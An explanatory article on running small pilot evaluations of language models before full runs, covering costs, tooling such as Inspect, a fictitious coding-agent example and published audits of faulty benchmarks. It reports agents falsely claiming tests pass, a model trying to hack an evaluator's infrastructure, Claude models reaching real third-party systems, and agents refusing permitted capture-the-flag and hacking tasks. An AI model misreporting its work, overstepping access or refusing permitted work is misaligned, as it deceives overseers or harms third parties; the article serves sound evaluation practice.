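# Piloting language model evaluations on a few examples before full-scale runs

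## What a pilot run is and who recommends it

An evaluation of a language model, or eval for short, tests what the model can do or how it tends to behave. Developers use evaluations to compare models and to decide whether a new one is ready for release. Governments and outside researchers use them to look for dangerous abilities. An evaluation consists of software, written questions and a marking scheme, and each of these can be faulty. A broken tool, or a marking scheme that rejects a right answer, lowers the score just as a weak model would. Many evaluators therefore start with a pilot run, in which they try a new evaluation on a handful of examples and read the output before running it in full.

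### The parts of an evaluation

Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour, broadly defines evaluations in *A Starter Guide For Evals* (2024) as the systematic measurement of properties in AI systems. In practice, an evaluation consists of a fixed set of tasks, a way of running a model on them and a rule for scoring the results.

A task is a single problem with a definite input and a criterion of success, such as a chemistry question with a known answer, or a faulty program with tests that the repaired program must pass. One try at a task is an attempt. Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can pass a task once and fail it the next time, and evaluators often have it make several attempts at each task. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, calculates in its January 2026 guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*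 that a model that succeeds in 75% of its attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

To run a model on a simple question, evaluators send it the text and collect the answer. For longer tasks, they put the model inside a scaffold, software that lets it use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, and act over many steps. Anthropic points out that the score then measures the model and the scaffold together. A clumsy scaffold can therefore make a good model score poorly. Evaluators call trying to get a model to show what it can do elicitation, which may involve better prompts, better tools or extra training.

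The complete record of one attempt is its transcript: the prompts, the model's outputs, its tool calls and what the tools returned. A grader, which can be a few lines of code, another language model or a person, then scores the attempt. Code is cheap and consistent but may reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A language model handles free text better but needs checking against human judgement, and a person costs much more. Evaluators also have to decide what the grader should look at. In Anthropic's example, an agent that books flights may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but success depends on whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

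Capability evaluations test what a model can do, while propensity evaluations, which Apollo Research calls "alignment evaluations", test what it tends to do. A model might be capable of helping someone design a virus but never do so. A broken tool can hide a capability in the first kind of test, and a confusing instruction can make the model appear to misbehave in the second.

### The cost of finding out late

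In a pilot run, evaluators run an evaluation on a few examples to check that it works, so the scores matter little. They read the transcripts, fix what is broken and run it again. The full run then covers all the tasks, models and repetitions, and produces the scores they report.

Suppose evaluators want to compare 6 models on 500 tasks, with each model attempting each task 5 times. The full run takes 15,000 attempts and costs $7,500 at $0.50 per attempt. A pilot with 2 of the models and a single attempt at each of 10 tasks takes 20 attempts and costs $10. If the evaluators skip the pilot and discover after the full run that the scaffold cut off every long answer, they must spend another $7,500 to repeat it. On these figures, a pilot saves money on average if it has more than a 1 in 750 chance of preventing such a repeat.

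The $10 doesn't include the time spent reading the transcripts, which may well cost more. If each of the 20 takes 15 minutes to read and the reader's time costs $100 an hour, the reading adds $500. The pilot then needs roughly a 7% chance of preventing a repeat to save money on average. For an evaluation that nobody has run before, that threshold still seems low.

A pilot run is more useful for catching faults that spoil the model's attempts, such as a broken tool or an ambiguous question, than for catching grader errors. If the grader is wrong but the evaluators saved the transcripts, they can correct the grader and rescore the old attempts cheaply. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) urge researchers to publish model outputs, partly so that others can recalculate the scores without paying to run the model.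 Regrading can't show what the model would have done with a working tool or a clear question.

Evaluators can also save money during the full run. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has released optstop, an open-source tool that keeps making attempts where uncertainty is high and stops where the estimates are already precise or stable enough. This reduces spending on a sound evaluation, but a faulty one would still measure the wrong thing, even if it reached a precise estimate sooner.

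### What a score leaves open

The main reason for a pilot is probably to find out what the scores mean, with cost second. Apollo Research warns that most evaluations will, by default, have several possible interpretations, and a score alone isn't enough to choose between them. A model that fails most of a set of programming tasks may be bad at programming, but it may also have lacked permission to install the software it needed, or have run out of steps just short of a solution.

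Biderman and colleagues tested GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model from 2022, on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, in two formats. In the first, the prompt contained only the question, and the software checked which candidate answer the model rated as the most probable continuation. The model got 72.4% right. In the second, the prompt also listed the candidate answers under letters, and the software compared the probabilities of the letters. The model got 26.5% right, about what blind guessing among four answers would achieve.

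The model and the questions were the same both times. Anyone who saw only the lower figure would naturally conclude that the model knew almost no science. When Biderman and colleagues examined the model's completions, they traced chance-level results of this kind to a failure to follow the lettered format. They write that if this format had been standard when the model came out, they could very plausibly have decided that their training data was worthless and wasted many hours of human and computer time on the wrong problem.

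Current models have little trouble with lettered options, but a low score can still be ambiguous. Anthropic advises that when one of today's strongest models fails a task in every one of many attempts, the task itself is most often broken. Its staff do not take a score at face value until someone has looked into the evaluation and read some transcripts. Reading transcripts is useful at any time, but before the full run the evaluators can still change the design with little effort, or add a small experiment to decide between two explanations, as a second prompt format would have done for GPT-NeoX.

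### Apollo Research's recipe

Apollo Research wrote its guide for people new to the field. Marius Hobbhahn led the writing and drafted the first version. For readers who would sooner start on a concrete project than study general skills first, the guide has a recipe under the name "Just measure something and iterate":

1. Pick a quantity that is interesting and worth understanding better.
2. Play around with the model, for instance in a chat window, to look for simple and unprincipled ways of measuring the behaviour.
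3. Turn that informal procedure into a formal one and evaluate the model more rigorously.
4. Identify the weaknesses and limits of this way of measuring.
5. Refine and extend the evaluation.
6. Repeat until the evaluation is sound and usable.

Like a pilot run, the recipe has the evaluator look for faults in the measurement before scaling it up, though it doesn't specify a number of examples or name a pilot as a step. A pilot run fits most naturally around the fourth step, when there is a written procedure to test and little money has been spent on it.

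The reasoning behind the recipe comes from Apollo Research's description of its own projects, most of which alternate between conceptual work and execution. Conceptual work means deciding which property to measure and which experiment would give strong evidence about it. Execution means coding, running models and writing up the results. Many questions in a young field are conceptually simple, so most progress comes from running straightforward experiments quickly. But Hobbhahn and colleagues think the evidence most relevant to safety could come from a few experiments that address exactly the right question, after weeks or months of thinking and tinkering. A pilot run is one way that execution can inform the conceptual work. For example, an evaluator who set out to measure dishonesty may find, on reading ten transcripts, that the model misunderstood its instructions.

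The guide also gives advice on getting a "feeling for the model", meaning an intuition for how models typically react to different prompts and what they are good or bad at. Apollo's researchers found this knowledge hard to write down and hard to pass on to people with a different level of experience. Much of it comes from play, in which a researcher comes across something odd, forms a hypothesis and checks it on a few more examples. Apollo's researchers admit that this is far less certain than rigorous research, but value it as preparation. For benchmarks, which are meant to estimate how often a behaviour occurs, they instead recommend using the model as little as possible during design, to avoid fitting the test to one model.

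All of this comes from the experience of one organisation, Apollo, which offers it as a current best guess. The guide reports no test of the method against others.

Hobbhahn returned to the subject in *A long list of open problems and concrete projects in evals*, a later collection of projects for newcomers that is undated but cites papers from February 2025. One of the easier projects is to improve someone else's published evaluation. Hobbhahn tells newcomers to start by reading its samples in great detail and noting everything wrong with them, such as syntax errors, wrong labels, or questions that measure the wrong concept. They then write a rubric from 1 to 10, with at least one sample for each rating, and have a language model rate every sample by it. Finally, they look at some of the highest-rated, lowest-rated and randomly selected samples, and revise the rubric until the ratings seem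 right.

This differs somewhat from a pilot run, because the newcomer reads the questions before any model has tried to answer them. Reading can reveal a mislabelled answer without the expense of running a model, but it can't reveal a broken tool, which shows up only when a model tries to use it. Hobbhahn allows between two days and a month for the project, and warns that a serious attempt to improve a benchmark for agents can take a small team several months.

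### ARENA's evaluations week

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, runs five-week courses in London for people moving into technical AI safety, with one week on evaluations. The following details of that week come from ARENA's public reports on the courses. In the course that began in January 2026, the evaluations week ran from 26 to 30 January. Participants worked on threat modelling (spelling out the harmful scenarios that an evaluation should inform) and on calling language models from code. They built a pipeline that generates test questions with a language model, learned to use Inspect, AISI's software library for evaluations, and then built agents and scaffolds. The guest speakers were Marius Hobbhahn and James Mann of Arcadia Impact.

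ARENA surveyed all 29 participants before the course and again on its last day. Their average confidence in designing evaluations rose from 6.4 to 9.3 out of 10, and their confidence in the subject as a whole rose from 4.5 to 7.9. In the September 2025 course, which had 27 participants and covered much the same topics, confidence in designing evaluations rose from 5.2 to 8.7, according to ARENA's report. ARENA held another course for 26 people in May and June 2026.

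These gains cannot be credited to pilot runs. ARENA does not list pilot runs among the week's topics, and the surveys compare people before and after an entire course, with no comparison group. The participants also rated themselves. Some in the 2025 course said they had not known how much they were missing when they filled in the first form, which would make the measured gain too small. In 2026 ARENA asked participants how accurate their first ratings had been, and roughly equal numbers thought they had overestimated, underestimated or correctly judged their own knowledge. The figures are decent evidence that people left the course more confident, but they do not show whether those people now design better evaluations or which part of the teaching helped.

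### The same habit elsewhere in machine learning

Starting small is also common outside safety testing. Researchers who experiment on language models often type a few dozen messages to a model by hand before writing any code, because if the quick test fails, they can skip the slower one. Builders of commercial products give similar advice, but out of a different concern.

In the letter *We Iterate on Models. We Can Iterate on Evals, Too* (2025), Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher and teacher, recommends starting an evaluation with something like 5 examples and rough metrics, then improving it continually alongside the product. Ng had noticed teams putting off automated evaluations because they imagined a massive investment, with 100 or 1,000 examples and carefully validated metrics. In the meantime, people had to read through dozens of outputs after every change to the product. An early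 test of a customer-service agent might check only whether it issues a refund correctly and ignore the message it writes to the customer.

Ng also proposes a way to tell when the evaluation is at fault. If a skilled human judge finds one system significantly better than another, the evaluation should give it a significantly higher score, and if the judge finds them about equally good, their scores should be close. If the scores don't match the judge's assessment, Ng would correct the evaluation. This works well for a refund agent, whose performance an experienced person can assess. It is harder to apply to a test for a rare or concealed tendency, because there may be no judge who knows beforehand how two models should rank.

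Anthropic suggests starting with more examples, 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures, because early changes to an agent tend to have effects big enough to see in a small sample. Both Ng and Anthropic treat the small set as the first version of an evaluation that stays in use and grows, whereas a pilot run is only a rehearsal for a larger run that the evaluators have already planned. Evaluators do much the same reading in either case, and it takes up a good deal of the work. In advice on building AI products quoted on a software blog (Willison, 2025), Hamel Husain says that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time on past projects, and tells teams to expect to spend most of their effort understanding failures.

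Biderman and colleagues, who maintain the Language Model Evaluation Harness, a free library for running many benchmarks on many models, state the advice most plainly. Their checklist of good practice includes "review a small batch of results and outputs before testing at scale". They explain that bugs in the code that generates a model's answers are very easy to make, especially when combining several benchmarks, prompts and kinds of model, and that catching them early saves time and computing power and gives more confidence in the results. Their library supports this practice with one option that limits a run to a small subset of the examples, as a dry run, and another that saves the model's outputs and score for each example. They do not specify how small the batch should be, and they base the advice on three years of running evaluations, not on a measurement of how many bugs such a review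 catches.

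## How to run a pilot, step by step

A pilot comes after planning and before the full-scale run. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) divides an AI evaluation into six phases and puts the pilot at the start of the fourth. By then the evaluators have set their goals, chosen their methods and preregistered the plan, which means filing a dated copy that others can later compare with what was done. They then run pilot tests, adjust the protocol if they find problems, and document every change before collecting the full data. The advice on individual steps comes from several other guides, which likewise rest on practitioners' experience.

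This section illustrates the steps with a fictitious example, including invented figures. A team wants to know whether a coding agent, a model that writes and runs software by itself, reports when a test still fails at the end of its work.

### The question and its possible answers

*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) advises designers of safety evaluations to start with the decision the results will inform, then work out which threats matter, which abilities those threats require, and at what level an ability becomes dangerous. They should agree on that level during the design, because a disagreement then does far less damage than one over finished results.

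*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly advises evaluators to define precisely what they are measuring and say what they are leaving out. It comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies in nine countries and the European Union. The guidance mainly covers automatically graded capability tests, but this part applies just as well to tests of tendencies.

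The invented team writes, "When a coding agent stops work with at least one test failing, does it say so in its final report without being asked?" The score is the share of such attempts in which it does. The team doesn't measure how well the agent repairs the program. It also writes down that a score near 100% would suggest users can rely on the agent's reports, while a much lower score would suggest they should rerun the tests themselves.

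It also helps to list the mundane explanations for a low score. The agent may not have detected that a test failed, it may have run out of steps before writing its report, or the grader may have missed an admission. Each would leave traces in a transcript, so the team will know what to look for later.

### Tasks and reference solutions

A few tasks are enough for a pilot if they differ from one another. Anthropic suggests treating a task as unambiguous if two experts in the subject, working independently, would reach the same verdict on whether an attempt passes. The task description should also make clear everything the grader checks.

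The team writes ten small tasks in several programming languages, each with one test that no honest repair can satisfy. In some, the test contradicts another test, and in others it needs a server that the agent can't reach. The team adds two control tasks in which every test can pass. Without them, an agent that always reported a failing test would get a perfect score. For a similar reason, Anthropic's evaluations for web search in its chatbot included both questions that called for a search and questions that the model should answer from memory.

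Each task then needs a reference solution, a known working output that passes every grader. According to Anthropic, this proves that the task is solvable and that the graders are set up correctly. Inspect Evals' *Cybench*, a ready-made version of a set of hacking challenges, includes "solution" variants that evaluators can run to verify that the challenges are solvable.

A test of a tendency has no solution in this sense, but evaluators can write an example of the behaviour they are looking for. The invented team writes an honest final report for each task and confirms that the grader accepts it. A grader that accepts everything would pass this check too, so the team should also have written a false report for each task and confirmed that the grader rejects it.

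### The first run

Inspect, UK AISI's evaluation library, has the features a pilot needs. Its *Tutorial* describes an evaluation as a dataset of samples, a solver that produces an answer to each, and a scorer that grades the answers. Each sample is a single task, and the solver can be anything from one model call to a full agent. The tutorial gives this command for trying HellaSwag, a test of common sense, on 50 questions during development: `inspect eval hellaswag.py --limit 50 --model openai/gpt-6-luna`.

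UK AISI's *Options* lists the settings. These are the most useful ones for a pilot:

| Option | What it does | Use in a pilot |
|---|---|---|
| `--limit 10` or `--limit 10-20` | Runs at most ten samples, or a range of them | Keeps the run small |
| `--sample-shuffle` | Shuffles the samples; a seed makes the order repeatable | Avoids a pilot on ten neighbouring, similar samples |
| `--sample-id 44,63,91` | Runs only the samples named | Retests the ones just repaired |
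| `--epochs 2` | Repeats each sample; the default is 1 | Shows whether results vary between attempts |
| `--message-limit`, `--cost-limit` | Caps the messages or dollars spent on each sample | Stops a runaway agent |
| `--no-fail-on-error` | Carries on when a sample crashes; by default one error fails the run | Shows all the crashes at once |
| `--no-score` | Saves the outputs ungraded, for `inspect score` to grade later | Lets people read before they see scores |

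The names may change, as Inspect is under active development; UK AISI's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 0.3.287 to 31 October 2026.

One strong and one weak model, with one or two attempts each, are enough for a first run. If the strong model fails everything, the tasks or tools may be at fault. If the weak model passes everything, the tasks may be too easy or the grader too lenient. Weak models also make a wider range of mistakes, which makes their outputs a harder test of the grader.

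When a benchmark already has published scores, the International Network recommends checking that the early results broadly match them. A large gap may mean that the company hosting the model is serving a degraded version, such as one with compressed weights. A new evaluation has no published scores to compare against, so its designers rely more on the transcripts.

### Reading before averaging

The hypothetical team runs 2 models once on each of 12 tasks, which gives it 24 transcripts. It should read all of them before looking at the average score. People who already know that a score is disappointing will probably look harder for excuses in the failures than for flaws in the successes.

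Inspect's log viewer, which opens in a browser with the command `inspect view`, shows the messages, scoring and any extra data for each sample. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* explains how to use it to catch grading errors. A grader that compares answers with a target may fail to find an answer in an unexpected format, or may find it but treat "1,242" and "1242.00" as different numbers. The viewer displays the answer the grader extracted, so a blank next to a failed sample is a reason to open the transcript. Users can also show only the incorrect samples, or group all attempts at one sample to see why they differ.

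For each failure, the reader decides whether the cause was the tools, the wording of the task, the grader or the model itself. These four categories are enough to start with, though METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has a finer classification. Anthropic's rule of thumb is that a failure should seem fair, meaning that a reader can see what the agent got wrong and why. Only failures caused by the model count as evidence about it, and the evaluators fix whatever caused the rest. In a safety evaluation, readers should also note when the model says it might be in a test, since it may behave differently if it suspects one.

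### Three rounds of repair

In the invented team's first round, the agents admit the failing test in 2 of the 20 attempts where a test must fail, a score of 10%. The transcripts show that the program for running tests was missing and every attempt to use it produced "command not found", so the low score isn't good evidence of widespread dishonesty. In 11 of the 18 failures, the agent truthfully said it had been unable to run the tests, and in the other 7 it guessed that they would pass. In the two successes, the agents worked out from the code alone that one test couldn't pass. The team installs the program and adds a line to the instructions: "If a test still fails, keep working on it."

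In the second round the score is 100%, but in several reports the agent claims that all tests pass, just after seeing one fail. The grader searches the whole transcript for the words "still fails", which now appear in the instructions. It even found an admission in all four attempts at the control tasks, where no test failed. The team replaces the word search with a model that reads only the final report and judges whether it mentions a failing test. The model's verdicts match the team's own on all 24 transcripts. The runs themselves were sound this time, so the team regrades the saved transcripts without rerunning the agent, and the score falls to 11 out of 20, or 55%.

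The third problem appears in the nine remaining failures. Three reports falsely state that every test passes, and the other six list the repaired features but omit the failing test. The instructions called for "a short summary of what now works". An agent could reasonably read that as a request for a general progress report, which should mention the failure, or for a list of working features, which wouldn't have to include it.

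To address the ambiguity, the team asks the agent for "a short report on your work for the person who will approve it" and reruns the tasks. The score rises to 15 out of 20. The team doesn't ask for the result of every test because its written definition says "unprompted", and that request would measure how the agent answers a direct question.

| Round | Fault | Repair | Score before | Score after |
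|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test program missing | Install it; add a line to the instructions | 10% | 100% |
| 2 | Grader matches words in the instructions | Grade only the final report, using a model | 100% | 55% |
| 3 | Instructions permit two readings | Ask for a report on the work | 55% | 75% |

The repair in round one caused the fault in round two. This is fairly common in software and is a good reason to rerun the pilot after every change. No attempts failed in round two, so a team that read only failed attempts would have had nothing to read. The 75% is still not publishable, because it comes from only 20 attempts at the same tasks the team used for its repairs.

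Here the team found each fault in the transcripts, and one repair lowered the score by 45 percentage points. Looking for faults in the transcripts helps evaluators resist the temptation to repair an evaluation only when its score disappoints and to stop once the score looks right. The International Network recommends recording what changed in each iteration, why, and how the change affected the results. A table like the one above would be enough, and it lets outsiders judge whether the repairs were fair.

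### How many examples

The recommended sizes vary because the sets serve different purposes. The International Network suggests an exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items for the first experiments by hand. This is enough to discover that a tool is missing, but probably not that one task in ten is ambiguous. Anthropic's 20 to 50 simple tasks are meant to be reused after each change to an agent. The AI Evals FAQ's *What’s a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025), published on Hamel Husain's website, recommends spending 30 minutes reading 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change. It also recommends appointing one expert who understands the users to make the decisions about quality.

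Anthropic and Husain both write for product developers. Rereading outputs after each change carries over easily to safety evaluations, but the half hour isn't always enough. It allows 36 to 90 seconds per output, which is fine for a chatbot's reply but far too short for an agent's transcript with hundreds of tool calls.

Product developers can draw tasks from real failures, but people who test whether a model would help with a cyberattack usually have no real cases to use, so they have to derive tasks from a description of the threat, as Gekker and colleagues propose. Safety evaluators also cannot count on effects big enough to see in a small sample. If a behaviour happens once in a thousand attempts, a pilot of 50 outputs will most likely contain no instance of it, though it would still show whether the tools and the grader work.

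In a pilot, one careful reader is enough for a question like "does the report mention a failing test?" For more subjective labels, such as how harmful an answer is, several people should read the same outputs, because they will often disagree.

### From reading by hand to automated reading

Once a small run looks sound, the evaluators enlarge it. The International Network advises alternating between small debugging runs and larger validation runs until they are confident in the setup. The larger runs soon produce too much text to read in full. If the hypothetical team ran 2 models on 50 tasks, with 2 attempts at each task, it would have 200 transcripts, which would take 50 hours to read at 15 minutes each.

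*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how to automate part of this work. The seven steps are to define the purpose of the analysis, organise the transcripts, explore them, refine the question, develop a scanner, validate it and use the results. A scanner is any automatic method for finding a pattern in transcripts, from a word search to a language model with detailed instructions.

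The first step is to read some transcripts by hand, and Dubois and colleagues warn against rushing it. When there are too many to read in full, they suggest choosing both passes and failures, and reading only the beginning and end of some. They also suggest looking at tasks where repeated attempts gave different results, attempts that came close to a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and models that solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

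The researchers illustrate the method with Cybench. They gave agents each of its 40 challenges ten times, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the low-scoring transcripts, they found that agents sometimes declined to take key steps, calling them "too dangerous", or stopped halfway. They then narrowed their question from whether the evaluation had worked to a specific one about refusals. They first searched for the words "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". This found a few cases, but models refused in many different ways, sometimes without using any of those words.

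They therefore built a scanner that had a language model read the whole transcript and choose one of four categories: no refusal, partial refusal, indirect refusal (avoiding the task without saying so) and critical refusal (never attempting it). They piloted the scanner on 10 transcripts and then on 10 more. During the pilot, the scanner's model sometimes continued the hacking task instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified its role in the prompt.

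In a validation test on 400 samples, the scanner chose the same one of the four categories as a researcher 99.0% of the time. On the simpler question of whether there was any refusal, its F1 score was 0.998. F1 combines the share of flagged samples that are refusals with the share of refusals that the scanner flags, and its maximum is 1.

The agreement is impressive, but one person supplied the labels, and refusals are easier to recognise than most behaviour of interest. While reviewing the results, the researchers also found that some agents gave up and claimed that the task was unsolvable or the environment faulty. They widened the definition of indirect refusal to include agents that abandon a task as unsolvable. In a pilot, someone should check the tools before counting such an attempt as a refusal, because an agent that says its environment is broken may be right, as 11 were in the invented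 team's first round.

Dubois and colleagues used Inspect Scout, an open-source tool that AISI developed with Meridian Labs. According to Meridian Labs' documentation, `scout scan` runs a scanner over a set of transcripts and `scout view` displays the findings. Evaluators can also attach a scanner to an Inspect run with the `--scanner` option, so that checks developed during the pilot also apply to the full run.

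A search for "command not found" would have caught the invented team's missing program within seconds, but the ambiguous instructions produced no error message. A scanner for "omits the failing test" would have counted the six reports that left it out, without showing that the instructions had encouraged the omission. Someone had to read the reports alongside the instructions to see that. Automated reading is therefore most useful for counting faults that people have already found, though a scanner with an "other" category can find some new ones.

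### Freezing the design

There is no agreed rule for when to stop piloting, but evaluators can reasonably stop once they have read a larger run with the same care and found no fault they would repair. They then freeze the tasks, instructions, scaffold, limits and grader, including the exact model that does the grading. Dubois and colleagues advise validating a scanner again whenever its underlying model changes, and it makes sense to do the same for a grader.

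The International Network recommends numbering each version of an evaluation and labelling every log as a debugging, development or final run, so that pilot scores don't end up in the published average. The logs should also record the model version, the company serving it and all the settings. The evaluators keep some tasks untouched while they fix the evaluation, and use those tasks for the reported score.

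If evaluators preregistered the plan before the pilot, as Carro and colleagues propose, they explain in the final report where the frozen design departs from it. They can repair a fault found during the full run, but they then need a new version number and must rerun or regrade every affected model before comparing scores.

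## What reading the outputs has caught

Evaluators found most of the faults below late, by reading the transcripts of a finished run or auditing a benchmark already in wide use. They presumably catch many similar faults in pilots, but few publish a bug they fixed on the first day. The late discoveries are still a good guide to what to look for in a pilot's outputs.

### METR's three kinds of failure

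Sorting failures by whether the tools, the wording, the grader or the model caused them is awkward in one case, when a model does the first step of a task and then suggests that the user finish it. The model caused the failure, but the failure is weak evidence of what the model can do. In its March 2024 guidelines for capability evaluations, METR instead sorts failures by how easily someone could remove them.

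A spurious failure has little to do with the model's underlying ability. A bug fix, a small change to the scaffold or a little extra training would remove it on almost any set of tasks. METR's examples include agent code that accidentally cuts off the task instructions, an ethical refusal, and an agent that submits its answer without checking it, despite having most of its budget left.

A real failure has no obvious fix, for example when a model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept or struggles to use information from earlier in the task.

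A tradeoff is easy to fix on the task at hand, but the fix may hurt performance on other tasks. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it reaches the limit evaluators set on its tokens (units of text). Evaluators could tell it to hurry, but it might then make careless mistakes on other tasks.

How a failure is classified affects the score. Evaluators first improve the agent on a development set of tasks they may use for repairs, then run it on a held-out set. If a spurious failure occurs on the held-out set, METR lets them fix it and rerun the task, patch it and let the agent continue, or count the attempt as a success. Real failures stay in the score. Evaluators can either patch tradeoffs like spurious failures or fix what they can on the development set and leave the rest in the score.

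These rules deliberately favour the model. METR wants to know what someone could get out of a model with moderate extra effort, because a determined user or someone who stole the model might make that effort. The rules suit other evaluations less well. Customers of a product run into its refusals, so a company testing the product shouldn't count a refusal as a success. In a propensity evaluation, the refusal may be the behaviour the evaluators want to measure.

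METR suggests identifying spurious failures in a model's behaviour by asking whether an attentive person with no expertise in the subject could spot and correct them, and whether they recur in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how hard tasks are, the failure is probably spurious. METR counts it as a real failure if the model's estimates of the tokens it needs are sometimes too high and sometimes too low.

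Evaluators still have a lot of discretion. As a safeguard, METR recommends that they write down the reason for each failure, so that a third party can check the explanation against the transcript. If the score falls significantly after they exclude or redo attempts, METR treats that as evidence of gaming. But METR had not yet conducted a full evaluation by this method, or tested whether the three kinds of failure are natural clusters. It describes its recommendations as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

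METR's later work on two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, illustrates the problem the scheme addresses. METR found that neither model outperformed the best public model it had tested, but it could not confidently put an upper bound on their capabilities. Small changes to the scaffold had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. A low score that results largely from fixable failures is poor evidence that a model is safe.

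### Refusals and disengagement

UK AISI analysed 6,390 transcripts of agents attempting capture-the-flag tasks, which are hacking exercises where the goal is to find a hidden piece of text, the flag. Nine models from two developers each made 10 attempts at each of 71 tasks. AISI anonymised the models as A1 to A4 and B1 to B5, numbered from oldest to newest. The pass rates looked unremarkable: they rose steadily with release date, and each developer's newest model solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

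The researchers then read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the tasks. Model B4 often refused to take part and typed its refusals into the submit tool, which existed only to check whether a proposed flag was correct. The scaffold set no limit on submissions, so B4 could keep refusing until it ran out of tokens. Other models gave up after a first try. They declared the task impossible, asked the user for help, or summarised their progress and stopped using tools, and in one attempt B2 ended by thanking the user and saying goodbye.

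After reading these, the researchers knew to count B4's refusals and submissions. About 30% of B4's transcripts ran to roughly 800 messages, and 95% of B4's messages in those transcripts were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 called the submit tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, or about 85 times per attempt. AISI concluded that B4 had not engaged with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. AISI could not say whether B4 could solve the tasks it had not tried, and thought B4's pass rate might otherwise have been much higher.

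The review also found that models A3 and A4 hardly used their reasoning mode, even though AISI had set their reasoning effort to "high". A pass rate would not have shown this, and it would have been wrong to describe the results as those of models reasoning at full effort.

AISI acknowledges that it had no fixed procedure for reading the transcripts and that some automated checks covered only a subset. The study is strong evidence that B4 often didn't try, but because AISI didn't rerun B4 with the refusals fixed, it doesn't show what B4 would have scored if it had tried.

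AISI discovered this after running the whole set. The refusals were so common that reading a handful of B4's transcripts would probably have exposed them, but reading A4's would not. A pilot with one strong and one weak model can miss a fault that affects only a third model, so it seems worth making a few attempts with every model before its full run.

### Faulty tasks and graders

An audit of Terminal-Bench, a set of technical tasks that agents carry out on a command line, found tasks that require a script but don't specify where to save it, even though the tests check only one location. As Anthropic notes, an agent can fail such a task through no fault of its own. The person who wrote the task knows where the file belongs and may not notice that the instructions omit the location. The fault is easier to see in a transcript, because the agent writes a working script and fails anyway.

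Anthropic describes a more serious case with CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published research. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42%. A researcher at the company then found that the grader rejected "96.12" because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks involved randomness, so their results couldn't be reproduced exactly. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and moved the model to a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the 53-point gain came from each change, but the first score badly understated what the model could do.

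Some faults change the ranking of models as well as their scores. METR's time-horizon benchmark estimates how long a task AI agents can complete. METR found that the instructions in several of the benchmark's tasks were to reach a stated score, but the grader required agents to exceed it. According to Anthropic, this penalised models such as Claude for following the instructions, while models that ignored the stated goal did better.

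Sometimes it's unclear whether the grader is wrong. In one airline-booking task from τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service, Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the task as written, but Anthropic thinks it found a better solution for the customer. An airline that wanted to know whether an agent would follow the intent of its policy might agree with the failing grade. Reading the transcript shows what the agent did, but whether it should pass depends on how the evaluators define what they are measuring.

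The largest published audit of this kind concerns SWE-bench Verified. Each of its 500 problems gives a model a bug report from an open-source software project and then runs hidden tests on the model's repair. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each problem, and a further team rechecked any fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the problems:

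| Fault | Share of the 138 problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they demand one particular implementation | 35.5% | The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentions |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the description leaves out | 18.8% | The description covers one bug, but the tests cover three |
| Other faults | 5.1% | |

The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI chose, which were ones a strong model struggled with. That is about 82 problems, so at least 16% of the benchmark's 500 have errors. The rate among the other 362 is probably much lower, since o3 solved those consistently.

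These faults had survived a careful review. When OpenAI assembled the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently checked each of 1,699 candidate problems for this sort of defect. Reviewers can't easily foresee every valid repair by reading a problem and its tests. But when a model writes a valid repair under another function name, the test run stops with an error that it cannot import `get_annotation`, which strongly hints at the fault. This is a good reason to run even a well-reviewed evaluation on a few examples and read the outputs.

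Reference solutions would not have caught these faults either. Each problem came with the original human repair, which passed the tests, but that shows only that the grader accepts that particular repair.

### Faults in the environment

A fault in the environment can cause problems outside the evaluation. AISI misconfigured one cyber task so that it was impossible to solve. The model kept trying to cheat, and went as far as running code on an external internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert, though AISI reports no damage or leaked information. Repeated failures by a strong model would eventually show that such a task is broken, but by then the agent would have had many chances to look for a workaround.

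Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real third-party systems during cybersecurity evaluations built by an outside partner. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the environment to the open internet.

Anthropic found three of the incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. That scan missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access, and the fourth incident, from January 2026, was discovered only in August. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. It had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts and found no other incident of similar or worse severity.

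A reader who saw a reply from a real website in a supposedly sealed simulation would have had good reason to stop the evaluation. But a pilot transcript would contain such a reply only if the agent happened to try to access the internet. It is safer to test the connection by hand from inside the environment before running any model there.

### False gains

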